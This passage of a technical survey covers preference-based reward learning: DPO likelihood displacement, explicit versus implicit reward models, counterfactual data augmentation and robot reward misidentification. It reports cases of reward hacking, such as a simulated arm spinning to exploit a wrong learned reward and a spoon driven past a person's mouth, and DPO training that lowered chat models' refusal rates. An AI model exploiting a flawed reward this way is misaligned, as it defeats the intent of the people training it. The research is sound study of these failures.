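| Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 67.1% | 74.6% |

In a repeat of the comparison with five random seeds on 40,000 pairs, accuracy improved by 5.2 points on Reasoning and by 1.5 points on average over all four categories, but hardly changed on Safety. The gains were largest among pairs with close vectors, as the analysis predicts.

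One of the pairs that NormBT got right and the standard loss got wrong is very close to a one-token pair. The task is to write a function that returns the largest prime factor of n, where n is not prime. The correct program checks each candidate divisor j with `isPrime(j)`. The wrong program is the same except that it calls `isPrime(n)`, which is always false here, so the function always returns 1.

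The weak update that a small distance produces is desirable when two near-duplicate answers differ in nothing that anyone cares about, because the label is then mostly noise. NormBT amplifies that noise along with the useful signal. Xie and colleagues think this did little harm in their experiments because people had annotated or curated most of the pairs, and pairs with equal ratings had been removed. Someone who generates one-token pairs automatically would have to do that filtering themselves.

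### One changed token can be a small or a large change

The gradient depends on the distance between vectors, and the number of changed tokens doesn't determine that distance, so one-token pairs don't always get weak updates.

*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the last-token vectors of certain different texts become arbitrarily similar as the texts get longer. The theorem compares a text with a copy that repeats its last token. The paper also tests Gemma 7B on two strings of ones, one a digit longer than the other. At a length of about 50, their vectors were nearly as close as the computer's number format could represent. The vectors also converged for strings of random digits, but more slowly. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the same convergence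 for two texts that differ only in their last token.

The position of the edit also matters. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so information from an early token has many routes to the final vector, while information from the last token has only one. Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 to copy a single zero from a long string of ones. It did much better with the zero at the start than at the end, where it began to answer "one" at a length of about 300. The models date from 2024 and the texts were unusually repetitive, so the lengths don't carry over to a current reward model scoring ordinary prose. The dependence on position, attention and surrounding text should carry over, because it comes from the architecture.

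A single token can also move the vector a long way. Changing "is" to "isn't" reverses the meaning of a sentence, so a network that represents meaning would tend to place the two versions far apart. Since d = u·(h_w − h_l), two responses whose scores differ by d points must have vectors at least d/‖u‖ apart, where ‖u‖ is the length of the weight vector. A reward model that scores the sentence with "Canberra" well above the one with "Sydney" therefore can't give the two sentences arbitrarily close vectors.

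Distances also change during training, because the network that computes the vectors is also being trained. Xie and colleagues found that the average distance shifted substantially over a run, which is why NormBT compares each pair's distance with a running average.

### Preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

DPO computes its implicit reward from token probabilities instead of a score layer, so training can make the chosen response less likely. The DPO loss falls whenever the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement, and they produced it with single-token responses.

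Their prompts asked a language model whether it would say a given statement. After a round of ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt and one pair of answers for 100 steps. They repeated this with up to ten different prompts and recorded the largest drop in the preferred token's probability:

| Model | Training preference | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained most |
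|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "yes" and "no" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

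When the two answers were opposites, the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". When the two answers were similar in meaning, much of it went to answers that mean the opposite of the preferred one.

The explanation lies in how a language model picks its next token. It computes an internal vector h for the prompt and compares it with a fixed-length vector for every token in the vocabulary. The better a token's vector lines up with h, the more probable the token. To raise "No" relative to "Never", DPO moves h in the direction

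(vector of "No") − (vector of "Never").

Every other token whose vector aligns with this difference gains too. Razin and colleagues proved that each of these other tokens' log-probabilities changes in proportion to its alignment, up to a term shared by all other tokens. The negativity that "No" and "Never" share largely cancels in the subtraction.

A made-up example shows the effect. Each token has one number that measures agreement: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". "No" minus "Never" is −1 − (−2) = +1, which points towards agreement. The three tokens start with probabilities of 10, 85 and 5 percent. A step of size 1 in that direction changes their scores by +1, −1 and −2, and the new probabilities are 46, 53 and 1 percent. The odds of "No" against "Never" have risen from 17:1 to 46:1, which matches the label, but the probability of "Yes" has also more than quadrupled.

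We can also treat the model in this example as a reward model. With β = 1, the implicit reward is the change in log-probability, which is +1.53 for "Yes", −0.47 for "No" and −1.47 for "Never". From a single comparison, the model has inferred that less negative answers are better. That fits the label, since an annotator who picks "No" over "Never" may well want a milder tone, but someone training a model to refuse would have meant something else.

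The problem depends on h being able to move. Razin and colleagues proved that if h is frozen and only the token vectors change, the probability of a preferred single-token answer can't fall. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, reached a similar result for a model in which only the last layer learns. They also analyzed pairs with one changed token in the middle of a longer response. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. After a small DPO step, the chosen response's log-probability changes in proportion to

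‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l.

The preferred response's probability falls if the gradients for the two responses overlap too much, and shared text makes them overlap. Under simplifying assumptions, the tokens before the edit keep their probability and the new token becomes more likely, but the identical tokens after the edit become less likely. The total drop in their probability grows with the length of the shared ending.

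Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The correct answer became more likely when it was the single word "Positive" or "Negative". It became less likely when the answer was "Positive sentiment", and less likely still when it was "Positive sentiment based on my judgement". The single-word result differs from the falls in the table above, so training on a one-token preference doesn't always make the preferred token less likely; the outcome depends on the model and the words.

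For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score. Add up the internal vectors from which the model predicts each token of a response, and call the sums H_w for the chosen response and H_l for the rejected one. The score is

H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖²,

and a higher score predicts more displacement. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from low to high CHES scores, and the ranking matched the amount of displacement exactly. Edit distance, which earlier work had proposed as the cause, didn't predict it, so selecting training pairs by edit distance wouldn't reliably avoid the problem. The CHES score has a blind spot of its own. If two responses differ only in the last token, the model predicts every token from the same vectors in both, so H_w = H_l and the score is exactly zero. It can't distinguish "No" over "Never" from "Yes" over "No".

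The same effect made two chat models refuse unsafe prompts less often after training meant only to make them refuse. Razin and colleagues had each model write two answers to every prompt and labeled refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so a separate reward model chose between them. DPO on the resulting pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 percent and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred responses also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

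These experiments date from October 2024 and used models of at most 8 billion parameters, far weaker than current ones. Razin and colleagues didn't claim that harmful displacement always happens, and they noted that developers had used DPO successfully. Later papers still treat displacement as an open problem. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one DPO step on one pair also raises the probability of responses similar in meaning to the chosen one. Over many pairs these side effects interfere with each other, which the paper suggests may also cause displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty for drifting from the starting model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) calls displacement a critical issue and treats DPO's objective,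 the gap between the two log-probabilities, as only a proxy for what developers want.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

An ordinary reward model with a score layer is also called an explicit reward model. Explicit and implicit reward models can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss, but earlier studies found that implicit models rank new responses less accurately. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the difference to implicit models' reliance on particular tokens.

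Their theory freezes the internal vectors and trains only the last layer. For an explicit model, a step on one pair changes the score of a new response in proportion to

h_new · (h_w − h_l).

The new response's tokens affect its score only through its vector. If a paraphrase has a vector similar to the original's, its score moves the same way.

An implicit model's update depends directly on which tokens appear in the training responses. Suppose those responses are the single tokens "Canberra" and "Sydney". DPO then changes only the vectors of those two tokens. The vectors for "Ankara" and "Istanbul" stay the same, so the difference between their log-probabilities doesn't change on any prompt, and the difference between their implicit rewards stays at zero. Razin and colleagues proved that the implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens therefore remains at 50 percent however long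 training lasts.

An explicit model can do better. If the score layer can rank all the training pairs correctly, its weights converge in direction to the smallest weights that separate every pair by at least one point. When the labels never disagree, these weights are the counterpart of the minimum-norm solution. How well they rank new tokens depends on the internal vectors. With the three features from before, the model would put "Istanbul" above "Ankara" as the capital of Turkey, because "Istanbul" is two letters longer. The theorem shows that explicit models *can* carry a preference over to new words, but not that they carry over the intended reason.

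In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement, this time letting all the parameters change. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit models were right about 2 percent of the time. Their theory allows for this reversal because, when two different tokens are likely in similar contexts, raising the probability of one can lower the probability of the other, so a paraphrase of a chosen response can lose reward.

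They then trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on two standard datasets, UltraFeedback for general chat and RewardMATH for mathematics. The average accuracies were:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | similar content, different wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | different subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
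| RewardMATH | same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | similar content, different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | different subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

For UltraFeedback, "different wording" means paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish. For RewardMATH, it means another set of mathematics problems. The explicit models did clearly better when the wording changed, but the implicit ones did 10 points better when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code. Reliance on tokens therefore can't fully explain how the two types differ, and Razin and colleagues leave open why the implicit models did better in that case.

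An experiment ruled out one popular explanation for why implicit reward models lag behind explicit ones, that they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Both kinds of model learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model reached 99.3 percent accuracy on new networks, slightly above the explicit model's 98.0 percent, but couldn't generate a single correct route.

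### Unlearned distinctions and wrong reasons

If a model still scores "Sydney" above "Canberra" on the capital question after training, it has failed to learn the distinction. If it gets that question right but also scores "Canberra" above "Sydney" on the Olympics question, it has learned a distinction for the wrong reason. The loss on the training pair can reveal only the first failure.

Larger updates help when the gradient is too small, but not when it points in the wrong direction. In the linear example, each step that raises the correct answer's lead by 6 points on the capital question lowers it by 4 on the Olympics question. Giving the pair ten times the weight makes both changes ten times as fast. NormBT rescales updates in this way, and Xie and colleagues say that their analysis covers the size of gradients and leaves their direction to future work. Similarly, in their prime-number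 example, a model that ranks the two programs correctly may have detected the bug, or it may only have learned that `isPrime(j)` is more common in a loop over j.

Weighting matters more when the data contain many pairs, because the model learns a distinction earlier when it gets stronger updates. Even then, weighting may affect only how quickly the model reaches the same solution. If the linear model trains on both Australian questions until it fits them, it ends at (2.197, 0, 0) whatever positive weights the two pairs have. Xie and colleagues went through their data only once, so their models could not make up for weak updates by training longer on those pairs.

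Accuracy on new pairs helps distinguish the two failures. The implicit model in the theorem scores 50 percent on unseen tokens because it was never trained on them. The implicit models that scored 2 percent on paraphrases had learned something that generalized to new pairs, but with the wrong sign, and more training on the same eight responses would not push them to reverse it.

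## Experiments on text classifiers trained with minimally edited examples

Counterfactual preference pairs grew out of research on text classifiers, models that assign a text one of a few fixed labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Researchers hoped that editing a text just enough to change its label would help a classifier learn which words mattered. Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and used models with at most a few hundred million parameters, so their accuracy figures don't apply to current models. Researchers disagreed about whether editing helps, and much of that disagreement stems from what the edits left out.

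### Film reviews with the opposite verdict

Kaushik and colleagues had crowd workers revise 2,440 film reviews, of which 1,707 went into the training set. Each revision took about five minutes. Workers also edited examples for natural language inference, a task in which a classifier decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. They edited the premise and the hypothesis separately, once for each of the two other labels, so about 1,670 original training examples produced 6,664 revised ones.

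The researchers then trained several classifiers on the reviews. The simplest was a support vector machine (SVM), which here gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. The strongest was BERT, an early pretrained language model. The table gives their accuracy in percent:

| Training reviews | SVM, original reviews | SVM, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
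| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both together | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,414 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

An SVM trained only on original reviews did no better than chance on the revised ones, partly because it had learned to treat "horror" as negative and "romantic" as positive. Workers had no reason to delete "horror" when they turned a negative review of a horror film into a positive one, so when the original and revised reviews are combined, the word appears in both classes and no longer predicts either. Doubling the number of original reviews hardly improved the SVM's performance on revised ones.

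Training on both original and edited film reviews also improved accuracy on other kinds of text. Compared with training on the same number of original reviews alone, it raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0 to 85.1 percent on Amazon product reviews, from 79.3 to 82.9 percent on tweets and from 85.3 to 89.4 percent on Yelp reviews.

In the inference data, the spurious clue was the hypothesis. A classifier that never saw the premises got 69 percent right after training on the full original dataset. Always choosing the most common label would have given 35 percent. The classifier got 44 percent after training on the combined original and revised examples, and 32 percent after training on the revised examples alone. The same hypothesis now appeared with different labels under different premises, so the hypothesis alone no longer helped much in predicting the label.

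Editing left traces of its own, however. BERT could tell original reviews from revised ones 77 percent of the time.

### Why editing can remove a spurious correlation

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, proposed an explanation that uses a linear model with Gaussian noise. A hidden factor z influences a causal feature x₁ and a spurious feature x₂, but only x₁ influences the label y. In the simplest version,

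x₁ = z + noise, x₂ = z + noise, y = x₁ + noise.

If the learner measures x₁ perfectly, linear regression gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0, even though x₂ correlates with the label. Now suppose the learner sees x₁ with a measurement error of variance v, while z and the other noise terms have variance 1. The weights become

w₁ = 3 / (3 + 2v), w₂ = v / (3 + 2v).

With v = 1, w₁ is 0.6 and w₂ is 0.2. As the error grows, w₁ falls towards 0 and w₂ rises towards 0.5, because x₂ carries information about z and therefore about the part of x₁ that the learner can't observe. The paper argues that a neural network with imperfect representations of text is in a similar position.

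An editor who changes x₁ without regard to z breaks the connection, so x₂ no longer correlates with the label and regression gives it zero weight, however badly the learner measures x₁. The paper also considers the reverse case, in which a reviewer's opinion causes the words. The editor then writes the review that the reviewer would have written with a different opinion, and x₂ again no longer correlates with the label.

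This account predicts that scrambling the words editors changed will hurt accuracy most on unfamiliar kinds of text. When the researchers replaced those words with random ones in the training reviews, an SVM lost about 11 points of accuracy on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp. When they scrambled the unedited words instead, it lost about 10 points on film reviews and gained 1.5 on Yelp. BERT lost accuracy on Yelp in both cases, 31.4 points with the edited words scrambled and 13.6 with the unedited words scrambled. Scrambling words that automatic methods identified as influential didn't produce the predicted pattern. The researchers acknowledged that their analysis was speculative and that a large gap remains between the linear model and real text.

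### When an edit changes only part of the reason

The explanation assumes that editors change every feature that determines the label. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, asked what happens if they don't. In their example, the premise describes a woman standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. This entails the hypothesis that the two children are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" makes the hypothesis contradict the premise, and so would changing "two" to "three". A classifier that has seen only the first edit may learn to check the verb and ignore the number.

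They formalised this with an example x = [x_r1, x_r2, x_s]. The first two parts are valid features, whose relation to the label stays the same in new data, and x_s is spurious. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the average of each part is y times a fixed vector (μ_r1, μ_r2 or μ_s). All noise has variance 1. A linear model trained by least squares on ordinary data gives weight to all three parts, including x_s.

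The editor then changes an example so that its label flips from y to −y. The best edit to a valid feature shifts its average from yμ to −yμ to match the new label. If the editor shifts both valid features, they still predict the label in the combined data, while x_s appears equally with both labels and, as desired, gets no weight.

If the editor shifts only x_r1, then x_r2 also appears equally with both labels. Its covariance with the label in the combined data is

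½μ_r2 − ½μ_r2 = 0,

and the same calculation holds for x_s. The learner gives both of them zero weight, since nothing in the data distinguishes a valid feature that the editor left alone from a spurious one.

Whether this is worse than not editing depends on how much the edit covers. Let the valid signal ‖μ_r1‖² + ‖μ_r2‖² equal 1, and call the edited share m = ‖μ_r1‖². Joshi and He measured error as the average squared difference from the predictions of a model that uses all the valid features and ignores x_s, on test data where x_s is unrelated to the label. When the spurious signal ‖μ_s‖² is also 1, ordinary training has an error of 1/6. Training with the incomplete edits has an error of

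(1 − m) / (2(1 + m)).

Augmentation therefore hurts when m is below one half. At m = 0.25, it raises the error from 0.17 to 0.30, and at m = 0.75 the error is 0.07. Joshi and He give the threshold as 0.767, but their derivation omits the covariance between x_r1 and x_r2. Including it changes the threshold but not the conclusion.

The threshold also depends on how strong the spurious feature is. If its signal is s instead of 1, the same algebra gives a threshold of 1/(1 + s). With s = 0.25, an edit has to cover 80 percent of the valid signal before it helps. A weak spurious feature does little damage, so removing it doesn't make up for losing much of the valid signal.

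### Tests of incomplete edits on real text

To test this on real text, Joshi and He sorted the human edits by type and trained a classifier on one type at a time. For natural language inference, they used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and 1,400 training examples, half original and half edited. The baseline had the same number of ordinary examples. The table shows accuracy in percent on three kinds of edits:

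| Edits in training | Tested on word replacements | Tested on insertions | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Training on word replacements or insertions improved accuracy on edits of the same type and lowered it on the others. Training on phrase replacements gave better results on edit types not seen in training, probably because phrase replacement is a broad category that overlaps with them. Accuracy on negation fell 14 points after training on insertions, which is a large drop even for a test of only 80 examples.

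The pattern was weaker on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, where training on word replacements improved accuracy on every type of edit tested. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edited. When Joshi and He repeated the inference experiment with 7,000 examples, 10 percent of them edited, the large losses disappeared. They think the ordinary examples kept the model from overfitting to one type of edit. Incomplete edits seem to do the most harm when they make up a large part of the training data.

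With the total held at 1,400 examples, adding more types of edit steadily raised accuracy on MNLI, an inference dataset drawn from ten sources of text. *Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls the underlying problem the "Myopia Phenomenon", in which models use the causal features that editors changed and exclude the ones that editors left alone.

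*PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tried to widen what the classifier learns by adding a loss that compares the internal vectors of texts in the same training batch. The loss pulls texts with the same label together and pushes texts with different labels apart. Most pairs of texts with different labels differ in more than a few edited words, so the model has to use the context too. With RoBERTa, the added loss raised average accuracy on five inference tests outside the training domain from 63.8 to 66.8 percent. Ordinary data with the standard loss gave 64.7 percent.

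Changing more of the text can also help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model write sentences that reversed the sentiment of the originals and kept their main concepts but not their wording. On text other than film reviews, classifiers trained with these sentences did better than those trained with automatic minimal edits, and in most tests better than those trained with human edits. The new sentences still had to be fairly similar to the originals to be useful.

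### Why the studies disagree

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on three sets of inference data: the 8,300 original and revised examples that Kaushik and colleagues had collected, 8,300 ordinary examples, and only the 1,700 originals. Training on the original and revised examples together gave better results on MNLI than training on the originals alone, but not better than training on the ordinary examples. They saw no obvious value in paying for edits to use as training data if an edit takes about as long as writing a new example.

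A likely cause is that the edited set was less varied. It contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size.

The studies look less contradictory when their comparisons are side by side. Each row compares edited data with the same amount of ordinary data:

| Study | Task and model | Test | Effect of edited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaushik and colleagues | Sentiment, BERT | Products, tweets, Yelp | 3.6 to 5.1 points better |
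| Kaushik and colleagues | Inference, BERT | Revised premises | 20.0 points better |
| Kaushik and colleagues | Inference, BERT | Original examples | 4.3 points worse |
| Huang and colleagues | Inference, RoBERTa | MNLI | No gain |
| Joshi and He | Inference, BERT | MNLI | 0.5 points better |
| Joshi and He | Inference, RoBERTa | MNLI | 3.8 points worse |

The largest gain comes from a test made in the same way as the training data, and so does a more recent one. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025), a language model edited premises while keeping each hypothesis fixed. The share of original-and-edited pairs on which a small classifier got both members right rose from 63.5 to 81.0 percent. Because the same procedure produced the training and test edits, this shows that the classifier learned the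 distinction the edits were meant to teach, but not that it got better at inference in general.

The task probably matters too. Words such as "excellent" and "awful" can express an opinion about a film or a toaster, so edits that replace them cover much of what a sentiment classifier needs in any domain. An inference, by contrast, can fail because of a verb, a number, a place or a negation, and a worker who finds one quick way to change the label has no reason to try the others.

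Edited examples also help pretrained models less. On Amazon reviews, augmentation improved a simple word-counting classifier by 15.7 points and BERT by 5.1. *Macro* (2026), which used a 12-billion-parameter model for topic classification, found that ordinary fine-tuning already achieved most of the available gain. Edits from one automatic method lowered accuracy, and only those from *Macro*'s own method improved it on both datasets. There is still little evidence on larger models. In October 2026, *COFFEQA* described counterfactual augmentation for fine-tuning large language models as having received limited attention.

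Edits can also strengthen a spurious correlation. Inserting "no" or "not" is an easy way to produce a contradiction, and Joshi and He found that negation was linked to contradiction even more strongly in the edited inference data than in the originals. On examples where the hypothesis contains a negation but doesn't contradict the premise, accuracy fell from 63.3 percent with ordinary data to 55.7 percent with edited data. Huang and colleagues also used an existing test set that adds "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis, which doesn't affect whether the hypothesis is true. The model trained on the 1,700 originals plus the edited examples did worse on this set than the one trained on the originals alone.

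### When edits remove the influence of single words

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, asked when editing removes the link between one word and a label. They define a competency problem as a task in which no feature on its own gives any information about the label. "Amazing" is more common in positive reviews, but a competent reader doesn't call a review positive just because it contains the word. The table of "Sydney", "Canberra", "is" and "isn't" fits this definition, since each word has an average reward of 0.5 and the reward depends only on the combination.

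One way to model a biased dataset is to suppose that a writer draws unbiased examples but rejects some of them. For example, suppose "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, but the writer discards each negative review containing it with probability r and draws another. The share of positive reviews among those with the word is then 1/(2 − r), or two thirds if r = 0.5. Collecting more reviews this way doesn't reduce the bias, but makes it easier to detect.

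Now suppose an editor changes these reviews but leaves "amazing" in place, and the edit changes the label with probability s. In the edited reviews, the positive share is

(1 − rs) / (2 − r).

The share equals one half when s = ½, whatever the original bias was. When s = 1, the edit always changes the label, so a share of two thirds becomes one third and the bias is reversed. This explains why Kaushik and colleagues needed both the original and the edited examples. The opposite biases cancel when the two sets are combined, but a classifier trained on either set alone learns a spurious rule.

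Gardner and colleagues checked two existing sets of expert edits. In BoolQ, the typical word had a label-change rate of 0.43, and most words in the edited questions had no detectable link to the answer. In the film reviews, the rate was 1.00, and the edited reviews had as many biased words as the originals. Their proof assumes that edits to different words are independent of one another and of the label changes. They say human editing can't meet this assumption, so they offer the result as a guideline for monitoring edits.

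Another argument for small edits is that ordinary data almost never contains two texts that differ by one word. A learner biased toward simple rules can therefore learn one whose output rarely changes when a single word does, even if the true rule is much more sensitive. Pairs of near-identical texts with different labels exclude such a rule.

### From labels to comparisons

The main lesson for preference pairs is that edits can remove a spurious correlation and still cover only some of the reasons one answer is better than another. Suppose developers build all their one-token pairs by replacing the name of a city. Length and layout can't explain the labels, but the pairs also contain no examples in which a date, a number or a missing "not" makes the answer wrong. A reward model could rank every pair correctly and still ignore those errors. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't fix this, but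 more kinds of replacement might, as they did for natural language inference.

The analogy is weaker when it comes to what training does with the features that the two texts share. Take a sentiment classifier that starts with a weight of −1 on "horror" and no weight on words of praise or criticism. It sees a horror review labeled positive and its edited version labeled negative. The first is a bigger surprise than the second, so a training step of size η moves the weight on "horror" towards zero by

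(0.73 − 0.27)η = 0.46η.

Conflicting labels thus train the classifier to ignore genre. But when a reward model compares the same two reviews, "horror" appears in both and cancels out, so the weight on "horror" stays at −1 no matter how long training lasts.

The objection from incomplete edits changes in the same way. Qiu and colleagues show that a classifier's standard loss favors the edited features over the shared ones, and in Joshi and He's model the weight on x_r2, a valid feature that the edits neglect, goes to zero. In a Bradley-Terry comparison with fixed features, shared features cancel, so a pair that shares x_r2 leaves its weight unchanged. One-token pairs should therefore do less damage to valid features that the model already uses, but they should also do less to remove spurious ones. In a real network, the internal vectors change during training, so shared features don't cancel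 exactly.

Comparisons can also record smaller differences than labels can. Replacing "awful" with "bad" leaves a review's label negative, but an annotator can still prefer one version. However, comparisons provide less information about the reason for a judgment. The crowd workers were instructed to change each review's sentiment, whereas a preference annotator who chooses between two finished responses gives no reason for the choice.

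## Reward-learning experiments in which the true reason is known

When an annotator gives no reason for a choice, it is hard to tell whether a reward model has learned the right reason. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the true reward function themselves. They use it to label pairs, train a reward model on the labels alone, and check what the learned reward depends on. They can also add features that have no effect on the true reward.

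Most of these experiments use simulated robots. The model compares two trajectories instead of two texts. A trajectory is a record of what a robot sensed and did at each step, and its score is the sum of the scores of its steps.

### Accurate comparisons, wrong reward

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied three main tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target, and the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a person's mouth on a spoon. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

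The experiment started with an expert robot trained on the true reward. To produce both good and bad trajectories, the robot acted at random anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of the time. Pairing 324 trajectories in every possible way gave 52,326 pairs, which were labelled using the true reward. A small neural network learned a reward from these pairs, and a new robot trained for a million steps to maximise it.

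| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The robots failed because the learned reward was wrong, not because they were bad at maximising it. In Reacher, the robot trained on the learned reward averaged 45.0 points under that reward, while the one that trained on the true reward and usually reached the target averaged only 3.4 under the same learned reward.

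The high-scoring Reacher robot folded its arm and spun. Fast joint movement was correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. The robot then spun much faster than any arm in the data, so even a small weight produced a large score.

In Feeding, the model misused a feature that does matter. It learned to reward a low signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of a low distance. Both measures fall as the spoon approaches the mouth from in front of the face, where it was in most of the training data. But the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head.

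Increasing the number of preference pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7 to 60.3 percent in Feeding, but only from 4 to 10 percent in Reacher. In a simpler task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on a robot's forward speed, 7,140 pairs were enough to learn a roughly correct reward.

### Distractors, label noise and hidden features

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. In Reacher, the robot did better as they removed more distractor features, such as joint angles and angular velocities, from the model's input. In Feeding, removing distractors didn't help, since the main error came from a relevant feature.

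A one-token pair doesn't remove distractors in this sense, because the model can still detect the features that the two responses share.

The researchers also tried four kinds of imperfect labels: Bradley-Terry noise, a slight bias towards the end of a trajectory, skipping pairs in which both trajectories were bad, and flipping 10 percent of the labels at random. Accuracy on new pairs stayed high, but the robots did much worse. Bradley-Terry noise changed fewer than 3 percent of the labels. The theoretical benefit of such noise depends on unlimited labels, but each pair here had only one.

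Hiding a relevant feature hurt performance the most. When the reward model for Feeding couldn't observe the food, success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 percent. (The first figure is higher than the one in the table, apparently because this test used a larger network.) The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. The reward model needed information about the food to explain the labels, even though a robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without it.

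Itch Scratching remained difficult even with every relevant feature visible, no distractors and perfect labels. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model never learned to combine these conditions. Performance improved sharply once the researchers added one feature recording whether a scratch had occurred.

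Two obvious remedies failed. Penalizing the robot for entering situations unlike the training data made its performance worse. Collecting new comparisons from the robot's latest behavior over 50 rounds did not fix the problem.

### Choosing better comparisons

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, had more success by choosing comparisons carefully from a fixed set of trajectories. They built six small grid-world tasks with misleading clues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. Successful agents stop at the goal, so calm water predicts success even though it earns no reward.

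The IMPEC method repeatedly picks the trajectory whose rank would give the most information about the model's uncertain weights. It then collects comparisons until it can place that trajectory in a ranked list. If the trajectory belongs above ten others, the method gains ten labels without a separate query for each.

With the same number of questions, IMPEC achieved a higher average return than the standard method in a task with lava to avoid (17.7 compared with 8.7) and in an empty grid (18.1 compared with 12.9). Both methods did badly in a task about finding the right door. Each average comes from only five runs, and the p-values for the six tasks range from 0.01 to 0.37. In a separate test, 2 of 25 IMPEC runs failed, compared with 6 of 25 for the standard method (p = 0.08). The standard method needed about ten times as much data to become as consistent as IMPEC.

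Choosing which trajectories to compare can help only if calm water and success sometimes occur separately, as when an agent stops away from the goal. If they always occurred together, no ranking of the trajectories could distinguish them, and the learner would need another kind of information.

### Saying why

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* describes an annotator who always prefers a robot that picks up a large red box to one that picks up a small blue box. The label alone could reflect a preference for either size or color, but the annotator's stated reason, "because it picks up the large box," favors size.

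The paper's method, ReCouPLe, uses the sentence as follows:

1. A trainable network turns each trajectory into a vector φ. A fixed language model turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. The reward is φ·θ.
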